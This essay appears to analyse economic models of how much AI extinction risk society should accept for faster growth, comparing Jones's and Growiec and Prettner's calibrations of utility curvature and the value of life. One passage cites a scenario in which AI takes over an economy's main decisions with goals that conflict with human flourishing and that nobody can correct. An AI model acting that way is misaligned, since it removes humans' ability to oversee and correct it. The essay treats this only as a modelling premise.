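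Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same family of utility functions with curvature from 0.7 to 2, and also find that the value of faster growth depends mainly on whether curvature exceeds one. They urge caution about such results because economists estimated curvature from individuals' choices, and few have applied the formula to a society that might become extinct. The decimals in the tables follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured a society's willingness to accept extinction that precisely.

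### Adopting now, later or never

At the break-even risk, adopting AI immediately is as good as never adopting it, but waiting may be better than both. Jones leaves safety research out of the calculation and acknowledges that it might be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further.

In his model, a small reduction in risk can make waiting worthwhile. Suppose γ is 2 and an immediate singularity carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction. The risk is below the 7.1 per cent break-even level, so adopting now is better than never adopting. But waiting a year is better still if safety research in that year would lower the risk to 4.8 per cent. People give up little by waiting because they already enjoy six-sevenths of the highest utility they could reach, and they are certain to be alive for the extra year.

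With log utility and an immediate singularity, expected utility is infinite as long as there is any chance of survival. Waiting a year for better safety would leave it infinite, so waiting would never be worthwhile. Because expected utility is the same whether the extinction risk is 5 per cent or 50 per cent, it can't be used to decide how much safety to demand.

### The working paper and later versions

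The figures of 4.9 and 1.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth come from the 2023 working paper, and Jones has since given lower ones. He told Gilson in 2024 that people would accept an extinction risk of about 4 per cent before allowing for lower mortality. In slides from two talks in 2025, he summarises the published article as implying a cutoff of 2 per cent or less when γ is 2 or 3. The working paper's 1.9 per cent for γ = 3 is within that limit, but its 4.9 per cent for γ = 2 is more than twice as high.

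Jones changed the model between the two versions. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, describes a form of the model in which individuals discount their own future at one rate and society discounts the welfare of later generations at another. The working paper combines both into a single rate. Jones does not say in the 2025 slides which assumption accounts for the lower cutoff, but a lower discount rate would be enough to explain it. With r at 0.45 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the working paper's formula gives cutoffs of 2.0 per cent at γ = 2 and 0.6 per cent at γ = 3.

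The change does not affect the argument about the ceiling, since the later figures for acceptable risk are even lower. It does mean that the working paper's 4.9 per cent depends on its assumptions and is not a settled estimate of how much risk γ = 2 allows.

### What happens when the future counts for more

Lowering the discount rate gives later generations more weight. For a singularity with unchanged mortality, this reduces the break-even risk whenever γ is above one and the economy would grow without AI. The next table keeps baseline growth at 2 per cent. Jones calculated the figures for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3 at discount rates of 2 and 0.55 per cent, and the other figures follow from his formula.

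| Effective discount rate, r | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 93.9% | 20.0% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 93.4% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.55% | 91.0% | 8.9% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 78.6% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

As the discount rate r approaches zero, so does the break-even risk. Houlden explains that a lower discount rate gives later generations more weight. With ordinary growth, later generations are richer than earlier ones, so the added weight makes the future without AI look better. After a singularity, every generation is equally well off, so weighting later ones more has no such effect.

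We can also measure the whole benefit of a singularity in years of life. At γ = 2, today's shortfall is 1 unit of utility a year, and ordinary growth shrinks it by 2 per cent a year. Without discounting, all the future shortfalls add up to 1/0.02, or 50 units. A year at the ceiling is worth 7 units, so eliminating the shortfall immediately is worth about seven years of life at the ceiling, however long humanity would have survived. The figure is about 25 years at γ = 1.5 and about two years at γ = 3.

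Extinction, by contrast, removes every year that humanity would otherwise have had. If that is a thousand years and all of them count equally, the break-even risk at γ = 2 is about 0.7 per cent, or seven years out of a thousand. For a million years, it is about seven in a million. At γ = 1.01 the gain is worth about 4,700 years at the ceiling, so the first column of the table falls much more slowly, though it too would approach zero given a long enough future.

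Jones explains the fall to zero by the infinite future that people would be risking and the finite utility that a singularity delivers. The result also depends on baseline growth. If g₀ is zero, the second factor in the formula is 1 at every discount rate, so the cap at γ = 2 stays at 14.3 per cent. A singularity would then raise utility from 6 to 7 in every future year, so a longer future would increase the gain from a singularity and the loss from extinction in the same proportion.

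Ordinary growth might also continue for a time and then stop. If it stopped once people were ten times richer than today, their utility at γ = 2 would stay at 6.9 forever. A singularity would permanently raise it by 0.1, and the break-even risk would fall towards 1.4 per cent instead of zero. A person who cares equally about all generations therefore needs a view on whether growth could continue indefinitely without AI. Jones hinted at one reason for doubt when he told Gilson that slowing population growth may not be such a problem if machines can create ideas. Without such machines, a decline in the number of researchers might stop growth.

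Under log utility, giving the future more weight has the opposite effect. At a 2 per cent discount rate, 10 per cent growth justifies a 36 per cent risk of extinction. The figure rises to 50 per cent at a 1 per cent discount rate and approaches 80 per cent as the rate goes to zero. Log utility rises by the same amount each year when growth is steady, so in the distant future people with 10 per cent growth would have almost five times the utility of people with 2 per cent growth. If the distant future gets most of the weight, a one-in-five chance of the faster path is as good as the certainty of the slower one. Two people who care deeply about future generations could therefore disagree completely about AI because one has log utility and the other has γ = 2.

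The appropriate discount rate is disputed. Houlden considers 2 to 4 per cent roughly in line with official practice in the United States and Britain, and says that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, generally prefer less than 1 per cent. But official rates usually apply to money and partly reflect the expectation that future people will be richer. The model already accounts for that through the curvature of utility, so the comparable rate for utility would be lower.

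Someone who doesn't discount future lives might still set r above zero. As Houlden notes, a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI has the same effect as a 1 per cent discount rate, because each future year is that much less likely to arrive. With no other discounting, a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year would put the break-even risk of a singularity at 0.7 per cent for γ = 2. A higher background risk would justify accepting a larger risk from AI, since people would have less of a future to lose.

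## How long to keep using a technology that adds risk every year

In the one-time gamble, AI either kills everyone when people adopt it or never does. In Jones's simpler model, the danger instead builds up for as long as people use AI, and society has to choose when to stop.

### The stopping rule

Each year of AI use makes consumption grow at a rate g and carries a risk of extinction δ. If society uses AI for T years, then:

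- consumption per person = c₀ × e^(gT)
- probability of survival = e^(−δT)
- expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Jones simplifies the timing by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive as soon as society chooses T, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. T therefore measures how intensively people use AI, although it is easiest to think of it as years.

Using AI for one year is worth the risk if growth (g) is 10 per cent and the chance of extinction (δ) is 1 per cent. With consumption measured in multiples of today's level, utility today is 6, and 10 per cent more consumption adds about 0.1 units. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything lowers expected utility by 0.06 units, which is less than the gain.

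At any later level of consumption, another year adds about g × c × u′(c) and costs about δ × u(c). The gain is larger than the cost as long as u(c)/(u′(c)c) is below g/δ. The left-hand side is the value of a life-year, so society should continue while

v(c) < g/δ

and stop when the two are equal. Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent it is 10, so people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

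Because v is about 6 for the average American today, AI is worth starting only if it raises consumption by at least 6 per cent for each percentage point of extinction risk it adds. The same ratio applies to periods of any length. A risk of 1 per cent a month, the cap that Gan discusses for each leading company, would be worth bearing only if consumption grew by more than 6 per cent a month, doubling in about a year.

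The size of the population and the discount rate do not affect the answer, as Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, noted in its summary of a 2023 talk by Jones. The population cancels out as before, and the discount rate cancels out because giving future years more weight increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

### Why curvature decides when to stop

Curvature has no effect on whether the average American should start, because Jones sets v at 6 for every γ. It matters afterwards, because v(c) rises at very different speeds as people get richer:

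- v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), when γ is above one
- v(c) = ū + ln c, when γ = 1

The value of a life-year rises partly because a richer life is better, but mainly because the marginal dollar becomes less valuable. People who have little use for another dollar would give up many dollars to stay alive. Under log utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. At γ = 2 it rises in a straight line, and at γ = 3 it rises roughly with the square of consumption:

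| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | v at γ = 1 | v at γ = 2 | v at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 69 | 649.5 |

To find the best stopping point, set v(c) equal to 10 and solve for c. Under log utility, ln c has to rise by 4, so consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At γ = 2, 7c − 1 = 10 gives c = 11/7, or 1.57. At γ = 3, 6.5c² − 0.5 = 10 gives c = 1.27. Jones's results for 10 per cent growth and a yearly risk of 1 per cent are:

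| γ | Best number of years | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, roughly the gap between the poorest countries and the United States today. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of γ = 2, they should stop using the technology before their consumption doubles.

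If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5. This is below the initial value of a life-year, which is 6, so the best choice is zero years of AI at every γ, including under log utility. Log utility therefore doesn't always favour taking large risks, but it makes the decision extremely sensitive to δ, since adding one percentage point changes the answer from 40 years to none. Jones says the range of uncertainty about the danger surely includes both risk levels.

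### The best amount of risk and the most that people should tolerate

In this model, people choose whether to take the gamble and how large to make it. The best size is much smaller than the largest they should tolerate.

At γ = 2, expected utility starts at 6 and peaks at 6.08 after 4.5 years. It then falls, returning to 6 after about 10 years. By then consumption has risen 2.7-fold and the total risk is 9.5 per cent, but people are no better off in expectation than if they had never used the technology. The following table compares the peak and the break-even point for a yearly risk of 1 per cent. The break-even figures are calculated from Jones's model.

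| γ | Best years | Total risk | Break-even years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 | 33% | 95 | 61% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 10 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 5.3 | 5% |

Faster growth would raise the break-even risk at γ = 2, but never above the 14.3 per cent cap.

The optimal total risk depends only on g/δ, the ratio of growth to yearly risk, and has its own, lower maximum. For someone with γ = 2 and v = 6, that maximum is 5.4 per cent, reached when the ratio is about 17. At γ = 3 the maximum is 2.9 per cent.

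Making AI safer can increase the total risk that people should choose to run, because they should then use it for longer. The next table, also arithmetic from the model, keeps growth at 10 per cent and varies the yearly risk:

| Yearly risk, δ | γ = 1: years, total risk | γ = 2: years, total risk | γ = 3: years, total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0, 0% | 0, 0% | 0, 0% |
| 1.5% | 6.7, 10% | 0.9, 1.4% | 0.5, 0.7% |
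| 1% | 40, 33% | 4.5, 4.4% | 2.4, 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 140, 50% | 11, 5.3% | 5.7, 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 940, 61% | 27, 2.6% | 14, 1.4% |

Under log utility, people accept almost twice the total risk when the yearly risk is a tenth as large, because they use the technology for 940 years instead of 40. The total approaches 63 per cent as the yearly risk falls towards zero. At γ = 2 or 3, people have little left to gain after a few decades of fast growth, so they stop using the technology, and making it sufficiently safe does lower the total risk.

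If γ is below one, there may be no stopping point. At γ = 0.7, a 1 per cent rise in consumption adds more utility the richer people are, and this gain grows faster than the utility of being alive. The value of a life-year, measured in years of consumption, therefore falls as people get richer. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, every extra year of AI raises expected utility, so people should continue forever even though the probability of surviving approaches zero.

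### When the economy grows anyway, or nobody can stop

In the simple model, the economy grows only while AI is running, which exaggerates what people give up by switching it off. Houlden worked out a version where the economy grows at 2 per cent a year whenever AI is off, and the risk arrives year by year instead of all at once. At γ = 1.01, which he uses to approximate log utility, the best period of use drops from 37 years to 15.

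The change is larger at higher curvature. In this version, with Jones's effective discount rate of 2 per cent, growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, people with log utility should use AI for 10 years. People with γ = 2 or 3 should never start, because ordinary growth would bring them most of the benefit within a few decades without the danger.

Houlden and Jones both assume that people can turn AI off. Growiec and Prettner expect the opposite in *The Economics of p(doom)*: once AI takes over the main decisions in an economy, they argue, humans will not get control back. An irreversible choice is much harder to justify, because people can't enjoy a few years of rapid growth and then return to safety. The next table shows the highest yearly risk at which AI that brings 10 per cent growth is worth having, calculated with Jones's valuation of life and a 2 per cent discount rate:

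| γ | No growth without AI, people can stop | 2% growth without AI, people can stop | 2% growth without AI, people cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 1.67% | 1.14% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 1.67% | 0.62% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 1.67% | 0.42% | 0.04% |

At γ = 2, the acceptable yearly risk is about a sixth as large if society can't stop using AI as it is if society can. Someone who accepts Jones's figure of 4.5 years therefore has to believe that society will be able to switch AI off by then.

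In one version of their model, Growiec and Prettner also let the yearly risk rise towards a maximum as consumption grows. With γ = 1.5, a 3 per cent discount rate and 30 per cent growth, they find that AI is worth having only if the maximum is below about 0.009 per cent a year. Much of the gap between this figure and the ones in the table arises because their utility scale places people today much closer to the ceiling.

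### Rich and poor, cautious and bold

Since v(c) rises with consumption, richer people should be less willing to accept extinction risk for more growth. At γ = 2, with 10 per cent growth and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, everyone would want to stop using AI once their consumption reached about $63,000 a year. Someone who consumes $20,000 today would reach that level after 11 years, at a total risk of 11 per cent. The average American, at $40,000, would reach it after 4.5 years. Anyone already above $63,000 wouldn't want to use AI at all. These figures assume that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate.

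Jones drew the same conclusion about countries when he told Gilson that poorer nations might tolerate more risk from AI than wealthy ones.

Evidence on what people pay for safety gives this prediction little support. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* combines many estimates and finds that when income is 1 per cent higher, the value of a statistical life is 0.5 to 0.7 per cent higher within the United States and just over 1 per cent higher in other countries. In Jones's model, a 1 per cent rise in consumption should raise the value of a statistical life by γ + 1/v per cent, which is about 1.2 for log utility, 2.2 for γ = 2 and 3.2 for γ = 3.

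If consumption is proportional to income, the international figure means that v is almost the same in poor countries as in rich ones, so both should want to stop at about the same time. The American figure would make v lower for richer Americans, so they should be more willing to take the risk than poorer ones. Richer people save more, so their consumption rises more slowly than their income, but it would have to rise only about a quarter as fast to reconcile the American estimates with γ = 2. These studies compare different people at one time, and one person's valuation might change differently as AI made them richer. Their results still fit log utility better than γ = 2, although many other estimates of γ are above one.

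People with the same consumption can also disagree because they have different values of γ. Jones expects those with a higher γ to be more cautious, and at average consumption they do stop sooner. Below the average, they can stop later. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, someone who consumes $20,000 should not start using AI if they have log utility, but should use it for about five years if they have γ = 2. At γ = 2 the formula makes money extremely valuable to people below the average, and it may exaggerate how much they would risk to get it.

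These disagreements matter because extinction would affect everyone, including people who would have refused the gamble. Jones told Gilson that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Such leaders might also go ahead because they fear a rival will. Their wealth should make them more careful if they have log utility or a higher γ. With log utility and a 1 per cent yearly risk, someone who consumes more than about $2.2 million a year should not start. With γ at 0.7, their wealth would give them no reason to hold back.

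Suppose society uses AI for 40 years, as people with log utility prefer. For someone with average consumption and γ = 2, this is as bad as a 22 per cent chance of dying immediately with nothing gained. If society stops after 4.5 years instead, people with log utility lose the equivalent of an 8 per cent chance of death relative to 40 years, but they are still better off than if society had never used AI. They could also persuade society to resume later, which would be impossible after an extinction.

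## How far below the ceiling people live now

With γ = 2, Jones's calibration gives the average American a utility of 6 under a ceiling of 7, or six-sevenths of the utility that consumption could ever bring. The remaining seventh, 14.3 per cent, is the risk cap. For any γ above one, the cap is the gap between present utility and the ceiling, divided by the ceiling. It depends on both γ and the level of consumption that has zero utility, because both affect the height of the ceiling.

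### The same curvature with different caps

The next table keeps γ at 2 and changes only v, the value of a life-year. It uses consumption of $40,000 a year and 40 remaining years of life, as Jones does. The last column allows for 2 per cent growth without AI, which at his discount rate halves the cap.

| v | Value of a statistical life | Consumption at which utility is zero | Cap in a single gamble | Cap with ordinary growth |
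|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4.8 million | $10,000 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 6 | $9.6 million | $5,700 | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| 12 | $19.2 million | $3,100 | 7.7% | 3.8% |

Whether a 10 per cent risk of extinction is worth taking for unlimited consumption depends on v as well as γ. When γ is 2, the risk is worth taking in the single gamble if and only if v is below 9, the level that corresponds to a value of a statistical life of about $14 million.

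The cap depends on γ and v only through the product (γ−1) × v, so a higher value of life can lower it as much as greater curvature does. The cap is 14.3 per cent at γ = 2 with v = 6, at γ = 3 with v = 3, and at γ = 1.5 with v = 12. Starting from γ = 2 and v = 6, doubling v lowers the cap as much as raising γ to 3.

We can also write the cap in terms of the consumption level at which utility is zero. Call that level z, as a share of today's consumption. Today's distance from the ceiling is 1/(γ−1), and the distance at z is z^(1−γ)/(γ−1). Since utility at z is zero, the distance there is the whole height of the ceiling. Dividing the first distance by the second gives:

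cap = z^(γ−1)

At γ = 2, the cap on acceptable risk equals z, the fraction of today's consumption at which life is no better than death. If that fraction is a seventh, people should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction for unlimited wealth. The same rule applies to individuals. With zero utility at $5,700, the cap is 29 per cent for someone who consumes $20,000 a year and 7 per cent for someone who consumes $80,000. A lower zero point lowers the cap because it makes present life more valuable relative to the ceiling.

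### Growiec and Prettner's limits

The choice of zero point has an enormous effect in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner revised in April 2026. (Growiec lists it among his publications as a 2026 article in the journal *Economic Modelling*.) They study "transformative" AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. Extinction in their scenarios depends on four probabilities:

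- that such an AI arrives
- that it then takes over the main decisions in the economy
- that its goals conflict with human flourishing when it does
- that, if its goals start out well, they go wrong later and nobody can correct them

If each of these has a probability of one half, the total risk of doom is about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept, rather than trying to forecast the true figure.

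Without an AI takeover, consumption in their model grows at 1.75 per cent a year. With one, it grows at between 5 and 40 per cent. They use 30 per cent when they summarise their results, which is the top of the range they give for the historical growth of computing hardware. Their utility function, with γ in place of the θ that they write, is:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

This is the CRRA formula without a separate constant to adjust. Utility is zero at C = 1 whatever γ is, death also has a utility of zero, and the ceiling is 1/(γ−1). The next table gives the highest risk of immediate extinction that their planner would tolerate for 30 per cent growth, at four discount rates:

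| γ | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

In one passage, Growiec and Prettner mistakenly give the limit for γ = 1.5 and 3 per cent discounting as 0.0028 per cent. The probability in their table is 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent, and they use 0.28 per cent when they summarise the results.

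They also write that a more patient planner tolerates more risk. This is true in the top row but not in the bottom one, where lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 per cent cuts the tolerated risk to about a sixth. In Jones's model with 10 per cent growth, a lower discount rate likewise raises the acceptable risk under log utility and reduces it at γ = 2.

Growiec and Prettner report several other limits for γ = 1.5, 30 per cent growth and 3 per cent discounting. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would accept it only if humanity had at least 196 years first. If AI might cause extinction after 50 years, the planner would accept a probability of up to 1.2 per cent. Both are the 0.28 per cent limit in other forms. People in this model live so close to the ceiling that every future year has nearly the same utility, so the expected loss from extinction is its probability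 times the discounted weight of the years it destroys. At 3 per cent discounting, the years after the 196th make up 0.28 per cent of the weight of the whole future. The years after the fiftieth make up 22 per cent, and 1.2 per cent of that is again about 0.28 per cent.

### Why these limits are so much lower than Jones's

With the same growth and discount rates, and v kept at 6, Jones's model gives an acceptable risk of 7.8 per cent at γ = 2, about 6,800 times the limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Curvature is the same in both, so the difference must come from how far below the ceiling people start.

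In Growiec and Prettner's formula, a person's distance from the ceiling depends on how many units they consume today, because the zero point is always one unit. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the starting value only as "today's consumption level" and says that it exceeds 1. It doesn't give a number, but a starting value of about 47,000 units, reconstructed from the results, reproduces the tolerated risks at γ = 1, 1.5 and 2 for 30 per cent growth and 3 per cent discounting. Growiec and Prettner posted the replication files in May 2026, and anyone who reruns them could check this number.

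At γ = 2 the calculation goes as follows. Utility today is 1 − 1/47,000, so the distance from the ceiling is 1/47,000.

- Without AI, this shortfall shrinks by 1.75 per cent a year and its weight by a further 3 per cent. Over all future time it adds up to 1/0.0475, or 21 times today's shortfall.
- With AI, it shrinks by 30 per cent a year and adds up to 1/0.33, or 3 times today's shortfall.
- AI therefore saves people 18 times today's shortfall, which is 18/47,000, or about 0.0004 units.
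- Extinction costs them the whole future, worth almost 1/0.03, or 33 units.

Dividing 0.0004 by 33 gives a break-even risk of about 0.001 per cent. In Jones's version, the gain from AI is again 18 times today's shortfall from the ceiling. But that shortfall is 1 unit, with the ceiling at 7, so the gain is 18 units out of a future worth about 230, and the break-even risk is 7.8 per cent.

In the reconstruction, a year of life at γ = 2 is worth about 47,000 years of consumption (v ≈ 47,000). The next table compares the two calibrations. The implied values of v and of a life-year come from the reconstruction, and the dollar figures assume consumption of $40,000 per person per year. The fourth column gives the paper's own results. The last column uses the same growth and discount rates but fixes v at 6, so it doesn't depend on the reconstruction.

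| γ | Implied v | Implied value of a life-year | Risk tolerated by Growiec and Prettner's planner | Risk tolerated if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 11 | $430,000 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | $17 million | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | $1.9 billion | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that their results are "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion, γ. But raising γ in their model also raises the value of life, v, because they leave the zero point of utility at one unit of consumption. Going from log utility to γ = 2 lowers their tolerated risk by a factor of about 40,000. If v stays at 6, the same change lowers it by a factor of about 7.5. Most of the sensitivity therefore comes from the value of life rather than people's attitude to gambles over consumption.

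A year of life worth $1.9 billion is far more than people's behaviour supports. With γ = 2 and v = 6, someone who consumes $40,000 a year would give up about $24 a year for the rest of their life to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying now. Over 40 years that comes to nearly $1,000, in line with the evidence that Jones uses. With the reconstructed calibration, they would give up about $33,000 a year to avoid the same risk and live on the remaining $7,000.

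Growiec and Prettner explain in a footnote that one unit of consumption can stand for the minimum a person needs to survive. That would be a sensible zero point, but typical consumption today is not 47,000 times subsistence. If $40,000 were 47,000 times subsistence, a person could survive on less than a dollar a year. Growiec and Prettner may have entered consumption in dollars, which would set subsistence at one dollar a year, although this is a guess. If they had used thousands of dollars, the tolerated risk at γ = 2 would have been about 1.2 per cent, a thousand times higher. With subsistence at $800 a year and average consumption at $40,000, it would be 1.1 per cent at γ = 2 and 8.8 per cent at γ = 1.5.

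Growiec and Prettner point out that having children partly insures people against their own deaths but not against extinction. They suggest that humanity may therefore be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death. If so, a v inferred from what people pay for personal safety is too low for this decision. This would justify raising v by some defensible amount at every γ, but it can't explain why v should be 11 under log utility and 47,000 at γ = 2.

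The choice between the two calibrations would change decisions about AI. Growiec and Prettner collect published guesses about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These range from under 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun, an AI researcher) through 0.38 per cent (a group of forecasters with strong records) to more than 95 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk). At γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28 per cent would rule out AI on every guess in the list except LeCun's. With v at 6, the limit is 16 per cent, well above the forecasters' guess.

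Their argument for spending more on AI safety is less exposed to this problem, because they calculate willingness to pay only with log utility, where the implied v is a reasonable 11. They find that a planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With v at 6, the figure is still 80 per cent. Both figures are so high because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 per cent a year forever, which is fast enough to make up for a seven-eighths cut in about seven years.

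### Lives that the formula makes worse than death

Jones chooses ū to give the average American a believable value of life. The drawback is that the same curve implies that life is worse than death for very poor people, those living on less than about $5,700 a year at γ = 2 or $11,100 at γ = 3.

Many people today live on less than $5,700 a year, and in the past almost everyone did. If American consumption has risen 18-fold since 1870, in line with GDP per person, the average American in 1870 lived on about $2,200 in today's money. At γ = 2, that gives a utility of 7 − 18, or −11. With 2 per cent annual growth, the average American life would have become better than death only in the 1920s at γ = 2, and around 1960 at γ = 3. Jones notes that people in the least developed countries, whose living standards are about a fiftieth of American ones, are not much better off than most people were through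 most of history.

The formula gives implausible answers well before utility turns negative. Jones credits Sherwin Rosen with the argument that v should not be less than one, because a person would surely give up a year's consumption in order to have that year's consumption. A year of life should therefore be worth at least what the person consumes in it. With log utility, v falls below one when consumption is under about $270 a year. The threshold is $11,400 with γ = 2 and $19,200 with γ = 3, so at γ = 3 the calibration already gives implausible answers for many Americans.

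None of this affects the risk cap for the average American, who starts at $40,000 and only gets richer. The problem arises when someone extends the model to the whole world by adding up everyone's utility. If one person in eight consumed a fiftieth of the American average and everyone else consumed the average, then at γ = 2 each poor person would have a utility of −43 and everyone else would have 6. The total would be slightly below zero, so under the formula this world is worse than one with no people, and a planner who followed it would accept extinction even without any growth in return.

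Poor people try hard to stay alive, which is good evidence that they don't share this assessment of their lives. So the curve has to change somewhere, and the risk cap depends on where. The table below compares three ways to keep utility from being negative at $800 a year, a fiftieth of American consumption. These are worked examples, not estimates.

| Change to Jones's calibration at γ = 2 | Value of a life-year for the average American, v | Utility at $800 a year | Cap for the average American |
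|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −43 | 14.3% |
| Lower γ to about 1.2 at every level of consumption | 6 | 0 | 45% |
| Raise ū from 7 to 50 | 49 | 0 | 2% |
| Lower γ only below $40,000 | 6 | 3.1 | 14.3% |

Lowering γ at every level of consumption makes the loss from poverty less severe, but it also puts the ceiling further above current utility. With γ at about 1.2, the average American should accept a 45 per cent risk of extinction for unlimited consumption. A single constant γ, v = 6 and positive utility for the world's poorest together require a γ below about 1.2, and therefore a maximum acceptable risk of at least 45 per cent.

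Raising ū adds the same amount of utility to every life, so the poor no longer have negative utility, but Americans have far more to lose. The value of a statistical life rises to about $78 million, several times the value implied by people's choices. Growiec and Prettner avoid negative utility in this way by setting the zero point at subsistence, which is so low that their limits become very strict.

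The remaining option is to let curvature differ between poor and rich. Suppose that v is 6 for everyone at or below the American average, so that poor people also value a year of life at six years of their own consumption. This roughly matches the international estimates from the previous section, in which the value of a statistical life rises almost in proportion to income. Utility below the average is then 6 × c^(1/6), with a constant curvature of 5/6, and reaches zero only when consumption does. Above the average, utility can still be 7 − 1/c, with γ = 2. The two functions give the same utility and marginal utility at today's average.

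The average American's cap is still 14.3 per cent, because nothing above $40,000 has changed. Someone on $800 a year now has a utility of 3.1 under a ceiling of 7, so their cap is 55 per cent. They would accept a much larger gamble than an American, but they would no longer prefer certain death to their present life. The sudden jump in curvature at exactly the American average is artificial, and a more realistic curve would change gradually. The example shows only that positive utility for the poor is compatible with both v = 6 and a low cap for richer people.

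This repair gives up the assumption that one γ describes everyone, and the case for a ceiling at high consumption relies on the same kind of extrapolation. With γ = 2, the formula breaks down when we extend it from $40,000 down to a seventh of that. Raising consumption by the same factor, to $280,000, provides six-sevenths of all the utility that unlimited consumption could add. Some people already live at that level, so economists can observe behavior over the range where curvature matters most for the ceiling.

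## What the evidence says about curvature

With Jones's other inputs, the largest extinction risk worth taking for an immediate singularity is 32 per cent if γ is 1.25, 16.7 per cent if it is 1.5 and 7.1 per cent if it is 2. Economists have estimated γ from investments, insurance, working hours, taxes, saving and self-reported satisfaction. Their central estimates mostly lie between 1 and 3, so they are compatible with anything from no limit on the acceptable risk to a limit below 3 per cent.

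Estimates of γ differ partly because the CRRA formula uses the same γ for risk, saving and inequality, while people may not have a single value for all three. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, a study of hypothetical choices, reports median values from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on the kind of choice, with the highest values in questions about altruism.

In a single gamble between extinction and a permanently higher level of consumption, attitudes to risk matter most. If the alternative to the gamble is decades of ordinary growth, how people weigh consumption in different years also matters.

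### Investments

Shares pay more on average than safe assets, but they tend to lose value in bad times, when people are already cutting back. An investor with a high γ demands a large extra return for this risk, because a dollar lost in bad times is worth much more to them than a dollar gained in good times. Economists can therefore estimate γ by comparing returns with changes in consumption. They use the "consumption Euler equation", the condition that an investor who has chosen well cannot gain by consuming slightly less today and investing the difference.

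Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion from 92 studies that separate dislike of risk from willingness to move consumption between years. In the earlier version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), the raw averages were 7.5 for studies in economics and 45 for studies in finance.

Elminejad and colleagues think average published estimates of relative risk aversion are far too high because of publication bias. An imprecise estimate is statistically significant only if it is large. Researchers and journals prefer significant results, so large, imprecise estimates are published more often than small ones. After correcting for this, they find a mean of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, depending on the method of correction.

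The gap between finance and economics weakens this evidence. Finance studies focus almost entirely on asset prices, while many economics studies look at the whole economy, and nobody has shown which is the better guide to γ. The high return on shares may also have causes other than the curvature of utility.

Elminejad and colleagues warn against reading a mean of 1 as support for log utility. Under log utility, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate should make people's consumption grow one point faster, as they save more now and spend more later. An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek put the response at about a third of a point, which implies a γ of about 3 under CRRA.

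### Working hours

Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, estimated γ from how people's working hours respond to pay. If someone who lives on their wages gets a 1 per cent pay rise and keeps the same hours, their consumption rises by 1 per cent, so the marginal dollar becomes worth γ per cent less to them. An hour's work now earns 1 per cent more dollars, each worth γ per cent less, so its reward in utility changes by about 1 − γ per cent. If γ is above one, the reward falls and the person has a reason to work less. If γ were far above one, people would cut their hours sharply whenever pay rose, but labour market studies don't find this.

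In the working-paper version, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (2006), Chetty calculated γ from 33 sets of published results on how pay and unearned income affect the amount people work. The values averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78.

These figures could be too low if people get more out of consumption when they work, for instance because a job makes a car more useful. People with a high γ might then keep working long hours after a pay rise. But they would also cut their spending heavily when they lost their jobs, and the studies Chetty reviewed found that spending fell by less than 10 per cent. He allowed for a fall of 15 per cent, which raised the average γ to 0.97.

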